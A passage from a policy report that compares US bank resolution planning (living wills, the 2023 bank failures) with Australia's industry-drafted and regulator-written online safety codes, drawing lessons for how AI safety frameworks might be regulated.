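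Some evidence suggests that the plans became alike. All eight American banks now use the same strategy, single point of entry, in which only the parent company goes into bankruptcy while its subsidiaries, including the bank itself, keep operating. Most companies in the next group instead plan to put their subsidiaries through separate procedures. The eight banks also responded to the 2024 letters in largely consistent ways, according to Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*.

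The same strategy may suit all eight banks because they have similar structures, and the FDIC expects to use it too if it ever has to take over one of them outside bankruptcy. But if the strategy has a flaw nobody has noticed, all eight plans have it. Similarly, if AI developers all used one regulator's test, they would all miss the problems it fails to detect.

### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, Signature Bank on 12 March and First Republic on 1 May. All three were among the 30 largest banks in the United States. Their failures are an imperfect test of living wills, because section 165(d) applies to holding companies, and Signature and First Republic had no holding company.

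They are a better test of the separate plans that the FDIC requires from large insured banks themselves. A living will explains how a company would go through bankruptcy, where its managers normally have a role. The bank-level plan covers what the FDIC would do after taking over, when the old managers are no longer in charge.

Gould thinks it makes little sense for a bank to write that second kind of plan, because the FDIC has to carry it out. By the same reasoning, if an AI framework covers how the government would respond to the theft of a model, the officials who would respond should write that part.

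When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC created a new institution on Friday to pay insured depositors. On Sunday the government invoked an emergency exception that let it protect the other depositors too. Gould doubts that either the bank or the FDIC had planned this.

The FDIC then ran Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as bridge banks, temporary banks that operate until it finds a buyer. Both lost large amounts of deposits and much of their value in the meantime, according to *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025). Travis Hill, who chairs the FDIC, concludes that selling a failed regional bank over a weekend is usually the best outcome. The FDIC sold First Republic directly to JPMorgan Chase, but it had more warning that First Republic might fail.

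Gould also points out that plans didn't prevent large losses at Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, that dealing with failed banks has cost at least $45 billion more than it should have over 15 years, and worries that planning contributed. But nobody knows what these failures would have cost without plans, and the estimate as Gould presents it doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Supporters of planning could also reasonably blame neglect by the FDIC, which didn't require bank-level plans from 2018 to 2021 and had too few staff to review them, according to its inspector general.

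Credit Suisse is a closer match for the biggest American banks. Switzerland's regulator, not the bank, draws up the overall plan for winding up a big Swiss bank. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead of using the regulator's plan. The Swiss finance minister said that following the plan would have been legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage.

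The part of the plan that would have made Credit Suisse's bondholders absorb losses also raised legal doubts. Hill reports that if the Swiss had imposed losses on bonds held by investors in the United States, American securities law could have led to court challenges. Officials could have discovered this problem before the crisis by rehearsing the steps with American regulators and lawyers.

Hill gives a simpler example of such preparation. The FDIC's rule requires a bank to list its key employees so that officials know whom to talk to if the bank fails. Many of the people listed in a three-year-old plan may have left, so it matters more that the bank can produce an accurate list when it fails. Similarly, an AI framework might name the engineers who can stop a dangerous training run. A regulator would learn more by asking them, without warning, to show that they can stop one within 30 minutes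 than by reading their names.

### Lighter requirements in 2025 and 2026

After the 2023 bank failures, regulators first asked for more planning. Mondaq's *Changes on the horizon for recovery and resolution planning* explains that the FDIC revised its rule for bank-level plans in 2024 to require more detail and more frequent filings. The revised rule strongly favoured plans based on a bridge bank.

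In April 2025, under Hill, the FDIC waived that requirement. Hill thought the 2023 failures had shown how expensive bridge banks can be, so the government had been telling banks to plan for an outcome it should try to avoid. The requirement still had some logic, since Hill accepts that the FDIC may not find a buyer in one weekend. The new leadership could drop it quickly by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. The same document waived a standard Hill considered highly subjective, which was used to judge whether bank-level plans were credible.

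In June 2026, the FDIC proposed further changes, including a rule that only banks with at least $100 billion in assets, up from $50 billion, would have to file bank-level plans, according to Roland (2026), *Differences emerge between US banking regulators over FDIC resolution plan*. The FDIC's Hill had also suggested that a larger bank could pay less for deposit insurance if it showed that it could quickly give potential buyers the information they need, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). An AI regulator could also reward preparation, for example with fewer routine inspections for a developer whose safeguards work in surprise tests.

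Living wills have changed less, because Congress requires them. The FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the plans of the eight American banks or of 56 foreign ones. In every earlier round, at least one of the eight had received a shortcoming. The plans may have improved, but Mondaq also attributes the milder letters to the Trump administration's deregulation and to staff shortages at the agencies. The agencies relied partly on four banks' own risk managers and auditors when deciding that those banks had fixed their derivatives problems.

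The agencies sent another round of letters in September, to 15 banks. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that they said there was significant uncertainty about whether American Express's plan would work, but issued no formal deficiency. The agencies can therefore publicise their doubts about a plan without starting the process that leads to sanctions.

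Gould would go further and have companies submit living wills only every five to ten years. Hill has said he expects to discuss changes to the process with the Federal Reserve, but hasn't endorsed that schedule.

The eight banks' next full plans are due in 2027, and the agencies have given them much less detailed instructions than before. If the plans become less alike, that would suggest the earlier guidance had made them similar. If they stay much the same, the reason may be that the banks have similar problems, or that no bank wants to be the first to test what the agencies will now reject.

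## Australia's online safety codes, where refusal leads to government drafting

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, can refuse rules drafted by industry and write binding ones herself. In contrast, when American regulators reject a bank's living will, even repeatedly, the bank still has to write the next version. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, replaced industry drafts with her own rules for two parts of the online industry in 2024, so an industry text and a government text exist on the same subject.

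The Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, provides for codes on illegal and restricted material in eight sections of the online industry, such as social media, search engines and app stores. Each code covers every company in its section, so it is closer to a minimum standard for AI safety frameworks than to a single developer's framework.

### From an industry draft to a government standard

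The Commissioner has to ask industry for a draft first. Trade associations write the code, consult the public and submit it. She can register the code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters important to the community. Once she registers it, companies have to follow it.

If she refuses a code, she can write an industry standard instead. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), she must first be satisfied that a standard is necessary or convenient for protecting the community or regulating the industry adequately. She has to consult the public on her draft, and Parliament can disallow the final version. (The European Commission could similarly have written common rules if the EU's AI code had failed.)

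The associations had some guidance on what "appropriate" meant, though the test is vague. In September 2021, seven months before the Commissioner formally asked for codes, her office published a paper with 11 policy positions on what the codes should contain and how industry should develop them, according to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*.

### The first round of codes

In April 2022 the Commissioner asked six trade associations for codes on the most harmful material, including child sexual abuse and terrorist content. They submitted eight drafts that November. On 9 February 2023 she told them that all eight were unlikely to qualify, gave reasons for each, and invited them to try again.

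The associations resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March. The eSafety Commissioner accepted five, refused two and postponed her decision on the search-engine code. Five drafts therefore went from probable failure to approval in under four months, before she had written any standard. The threat of a standard may have helped, but so may her written reasons, in which she explained what the associations needed to fix.

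The draft search-engine code didn't deal with the new risks from generative AI, which Microsoft and Google had announced they would build into their search engines. eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse* quotes the Commissioner saying that the original "would have been out of date before it commenced".

The associations sent her a revised code on 6 July, received more comments and sent another on 14 August, according to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023). She approved it on 7 September, just over three months after postponing her decision. *Special Edition* (2023), a newsletter from Communications Alliance, one of the associations, had said that she might write a standard if the revision wasn't good enough. Industry therefore knew about the threat, though the search companies may also have agreed that their code had to cover their own new products.

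### Why she refused two codes

One of the refused codes covered messaging, email, online gaming and dating services. The Commissioner objected that it didn't require private or encrypted messaging services to detect and remove known child sexual abuse and terrorist material, even if they could. It also let email providers operate without any trust and safety staff, and required many companies to do very little to disrupt abuse.

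The other code covered "designated internet services", which include most websites and apps. Her main objection was about services where people store files and photos. *eSafety's decision to reject online safety codes welcomed* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) reports that International Justice Mission Australia, a child-protection group, supported both refusals.

### Two texts on file storage

The refused code required only the highest-risk websites and apps to search for known child sexual abuse material, meaning images and videos that a specialist organisation has already verified. The organisation gives each one a digital fingerprint, and a company can compare files with a list of these fingerprints without anyone looking at the files.

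The associations put storage services in a separate category without this duty. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for refusing the code records that the Commissioner had suggested adding the duty. The associations declined "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". She replied that fingerprint tools protect privacy and are widely available, and that some major storage companies already used them.

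The code also required storage companies to have a process for dealing with customers who broke their rules. But a company didn't have to enforce those rules if it considered itself incapable of reviewing the material. The Commissioner worried that companies would judge their capability by how their services already worked, and never change the design. She pointed out that even a company that couldn't inspect a file could question the customer or send a warning.

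Her office then used the refused codes as the starting point for its own standards. The table compares the two texts on storage services.

| | Industry's refused code, March 2023 | Commissioner's standard, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child sexual abuse material | No duty to look for it | Detect and remove it where technically feasible and reasonably practicable |
| Known terrorist material | No duty to look for it | A similar duty, but limited for files at rest in storage |
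| Investment in better tools | No duty | A development programme, for services with more than 500,000 monthly users in Australia |
| When the company can't inspect material | It may leave its own rules unenforced | It must take other appropriate action |

The Commissioner's text is stricter on every point. It is also clearer about who is exempt from a duty, because the industry version relied on a company's assessment of itself. Under the standard, the Commissioner can ask a company to report why detection isn't technically feasible.

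However, a company can consider the expected cost when deciding what is feasible, if that cost is unreasonable given the risk. Child-rights groups thought this might leave platforms with little responsibility to put children first. The exemption resembles the one FERC struggled to narrow in the cold-weather standard, but in Australia the regulator wrote it herself.

The standard is less clear about which services it covers. Mark Nottingham, who writes about internet technology, compiled questions for website owners, and his short answer to whether the standard applied to their service was "yes, even that one." eSafety estimated that up to 6.7 million Australian services could eventually fall under the two standards, but that only about 2,045 were likely to face any costs. The industry code had the same problem because the Act itself defines the category this broadly.

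Industry's wording was sometimes better. The Commissioner's first draft assigned a service to a standard according to its main "functionality", whereas the registered codes used its main "purpose". Companies asked her to use the same test as the codes, and she did.

### The dispute over encryption

The Commissioner published drafts of both standards on 20 November 2023 and received 51 submissions, in which her office identified about 200 separate issues. Privacy groups were most concerned about end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it.

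A company that can't read its users' messages can't easily check them for illegal images. The draft excused companies from checking when it wasn't technically feasible, but didn't mention encryption. Privacy groups and large technology companies feared that a service might have to weaken its encryption to comply.

Under the final standard, no service has to build a systemic weakness, create a new way to decrypt messages or make its encryption less effective. A messaging service that can't detect known material still has to take other steps to disrupt and deter abuse. Critics had also complained that the feasibility exception didn't cover these other steps. The Commissioner responded by clarifying that whether a measure is "appropriate" depends partly on whether it is proportionate.

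These changes bring the standard closer to the code she had refused, at least for encrypted services. The biggest practical difference between the two is probably for services that can already see what their users send, such as ordinary email. She had refused that code partly because it didn't require storage services to look for known terrorist material, but after the consultation she also limited this duty for files that were only being stored.

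The commissioner's first drafts needed major corrections, which she discovered by publishing them. But the duty to detect known child sexual abuse material remained, so it would be unfair to conclude that she should have accepted the industry codes. An AI regulator drafting a rule on monitoring might make a similar mistake, such as requiring developers to store so much of their customers' data that it creates a new security risk. The regulator would need to let outsiders find such problems before the rule took effect.

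### What the Commissioner knew about the companies

The eSafety Commissioner's office didn't know how many services the standards would cover, or exactly what safety technology those services already used. Some companies said compliance would be a heavy financial burden, but none gave an estimate when the office asked, so it had to use figures from a British study of a much broader law.

She knew more about the largest companies because she had a separate power to question them. In August 2022 she sent legal notices to seven providers, including Apple, Meta and Microsoft, asking what they did about child sexual exploitation. Some companies used fingerprint tools on all the services she asked about, and others on only some. The companies took between four minutes and two days to respond to users' reports, or 19 days if a case needed a second review. One company told her that no technology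 was good enough to find new abuse material or detect grooming, although others already used tools for one or the other.

A regulator that questions several companies can discover that one routinely does what another calls impossible. A trade association may know this too, but it has to write a code that its members will accept. This may be why the storage code left out tools that some storage companies already used. Stelling and colleagues found that good practices spread slowly among AI developers too.

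An AI regulator that might have to draft rules should therefore have the power to question developers well beforehand. It might learn that one developer gives specialists two weeks to test a model for biological weapons risks while another relies on a multiple-choice quiz. The regulator would then have a realistic starting point for a standard, and the second developer would struggle to argue that better testing was impossible.

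### A year without rules

The associations took almost a year to produce their final drafts. The Commissioner refused two of them, published draft standards nearly six months after the refusal, and registered final ones nearly 13 months after it. The standards took effect on 22 December 2024, so storage and messaging services went without binding duties to prevent abuse for about a year longer than social media companies, whose code took effect in December 2023.

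During that year, the Commissioner could still order a service to remove specific illegal material, but only after somebody had posted it. The companies could keep operating with no new rules to follow, so they lost nothing in the short term when she refused their codes.

The standards took effect more than 18 months after the refusals. Such a delay would be a bigger problem in AI, because a developer can release several models in that time. Preparing a draft in advance, or using temporary rules like those for fisheries, would shorten the delay.

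### Why industry might let the government write

The two refusals count against the idea that the threat of government drafting makes industry submit better rules. The associations knew the Commissioner could write a standard. She had told them which duty was missing from the storage code, and they still left it out.

The companies may have thought that the eSafety Commissioner wouldn't write the rules herself. But a company might also have reasons to prefer a government text. A storage company that chooses to scan its customers' files may lose some customers. If the law requires scanning, the company can blame the law, and its competitors have to scan too. Schelling made the same point about safety helmets. Companies that opposed scanning also had allies in the public consultation, since privacy groups shared many of their concerns.

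The threat of government drafting loses its force if companies expect to be comfortable with the government's rules, or would rather the government took the blame for them. AI developers might well feel this way about a costly safeguard they would all have to adopt.

### Direct regulation in the official analysis

eSafety's impact analysis of June 2024 compared three options for these two sections of industry: leaving things as they were, continuing with industry codes, and regulating directly through standards. It recommended direct regulation. After about two years of work by the associations, eSafety did not expect further discussion to produce codes that met the legal test. It also noted that it could enforce a standard's main obligations more readily than those in the draft codes, with penalties of up to A$782,500.

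The analysis concluded that standards had the highest net benefit, but eSafety could not quantify the harm they would prevent. The office was also recommending its own text over one it had already refused. Its case for some binding duty on storage services is strong, but this doesn't show that government drafting works better in general. eSafety kept the six industry codes for the other sections and said industry had the technical expertise to write good ones.

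eSafety planned to judge the results by tracking whether companies filed their reports on time and how much known material they found and removed. It admitted that it had little earlier data for comparison.

A better comparison may now be possible, because one regulator enforces industry-written codes alongside standards that it wrote itself. Some companies are subject to both. Meta's Instagram comes under an industry code for social media services, while its messaging service WhatsApp comes under the Commissioner's standard. A researcher could check whether the same company breaks one kind of rule more often than the other. The comparison would be imperfect, because private messages are harder to police than public posts, and the Commissioner had to write standards where industry was most reluctant.

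### The second round and AI chatbots

In July 2024 the Commissioner asked industry for a second set of codes, this time to protect children from pornography and other unsuitable material, including content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The drafts were due that December, but she granted several extensions at industry's request.

In June 2025 the eSafety Commissioner accepted three codes, for search engines, hosting services and internet providers. Trade groups had redrafted all three, according to Everingham in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes*. She wanted further commitments in the others, including those for app stores, social media and AI.

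She was particularly concerned about chatbots and wanted companies to build in guardrails for conversations with children. She said industry had offered the week before to make some of the changes she wanted. If the codes still weren't good enough, eSafety quoted her as saying, "I will move to developing mandatory standards."

She registered the remaining six codes on 9 September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026. Mondaq's *New Online Safety Codes Require Age Verification For Explicit Content* explains that one of the social media codes covers services with AI companion chatbots. The duties vary between services. The most significant include checking users' ages by more than just asking them, providing parental controls, and detecting and filtering unsuitable material.

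### Whether the example of 2023 changed the drafts

The Commissioner refused two of eight codes in the first round and none of nine in the second. One explanation is that the trade associations had seen her write two standards and believed she might write more. They offered changes on chatbots while she was openly considering another standard, which fits this explanation.

But the example of 2023 doesn't seem to have made the industry associations' first drafts good enough. They had to redraft three codes before the Commissioner accepted them in June, and she sought more commitments on the rest. If the threat of government drafting had an effect, it probably made the associations willing to concede more in later negotiations. They had little reason to open with their best offer, since the Commissioner normally gave them comments and another chance before refusing anything.

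The subject had also changed. The first round asked companies to search private files and messages, which many of them opposed on principle. The second was mostly about keeping children away from material that adults are allowed to see, and Australia was introducing a minimum age for social media accounts. Companies that expected to check ages anyway had less reason to resist a code that required it. The Commissioner might also have become more willing to accept an imperfect code after spending a year writing standards.

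A researcher could test this by comparing the first drafts in each round with what the Commissioner had asked for. If the second round's drafts met more of her requests before she commented, industry probably learned something from the earlier refusals. The researcher would have to allow for some requests being easier to meet than others, perhaps by looking only at duties that appeared in both rounds, such as investing in better detection.

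The second round provides a little evidence about commitment. Aylo, which owns several large pornography sites, helped write the codes and has since changed its Australian service so users must pay for explicit content, according to Biometric Update's *Australian regulators roll out new age assurance guidance, enforceable industry codes*. Taking part may have made Aylo readier to comply, but it also faced penalties if it didn't, and a company that helps write a rule can try to make it suit its business.

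### A privacy code that the regulator drafts from the start

Australia took a different approach to children's privacy. A 2024 law required the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, to draft the Children's Online Privacy Code itself, though industry can comment on it.

Mondaq's *TMT trends 2026* reports that the office first consulted children, parents and carers, then industry, academics and civil society groups. Children complained that privacy policies were too long and technical, and they strongly wanted to be able to delete their data. A trade association might also have consulted children, but it would have had less reason to start with them.

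The office released its draft on 31 March 2026 and took public comments until 5 June. National Law Review's *Australia’s Exposure Draft Children’s Online Privacy Code* (2026) describes the draft as ambitious. The draft would give children a right to have their data deleted and restrict direct marketing to them. Before collecting personal information, a service would normally have to take reasonable steps to find out the user's age. The draft would also cover some services that aren't aimed at children, such as apps that daycare centres use to send updates to parents.

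The law requires the office to register the final code by 10 December 2026. When the draft came out, the office had not announced when companies would have to start complying. It is therefore too early to know whether the code will protect children better than an industry code would have, or whether companies will follow it willingly.

The table shows how long each of these texts took from the formal request, or from the law that required it, until registration.

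| Text | First drafter | Started | Registered | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five first-round codes | Industry | April 2022 | June 2023 | 14 |
| Search-engine code | Industry | April 2022 | September 2023 | 17 |
| Two standards | Industry, then the Commissioner | April 2022 | June 2024 | 26 |
| Nine second-round codes | Industry | July 2024 | June and September 2025 | 11 to 14 |
| Children's Online Privacy Code | Privacy regulator | Late 2024 | Due December 2026 | About 24 |

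The industry codes were the quickest, though the privacy office consulted more widely and was covering new ground. The two standards took longest because industry and the government each spent about a year drafting. A legislature that expects industry to refuse a particular safeguard could avoid this duplication by having the regulator draft from the start.

Whoever writes the first draft also decides what everyone else has to argue about. On file storage, the eSafety Commissioner had to ask the associations to add a duty, and they could refuse until she took over the drafting. When the privacy office publishes a draft containing a duty, companies have to explain why it should be removed.
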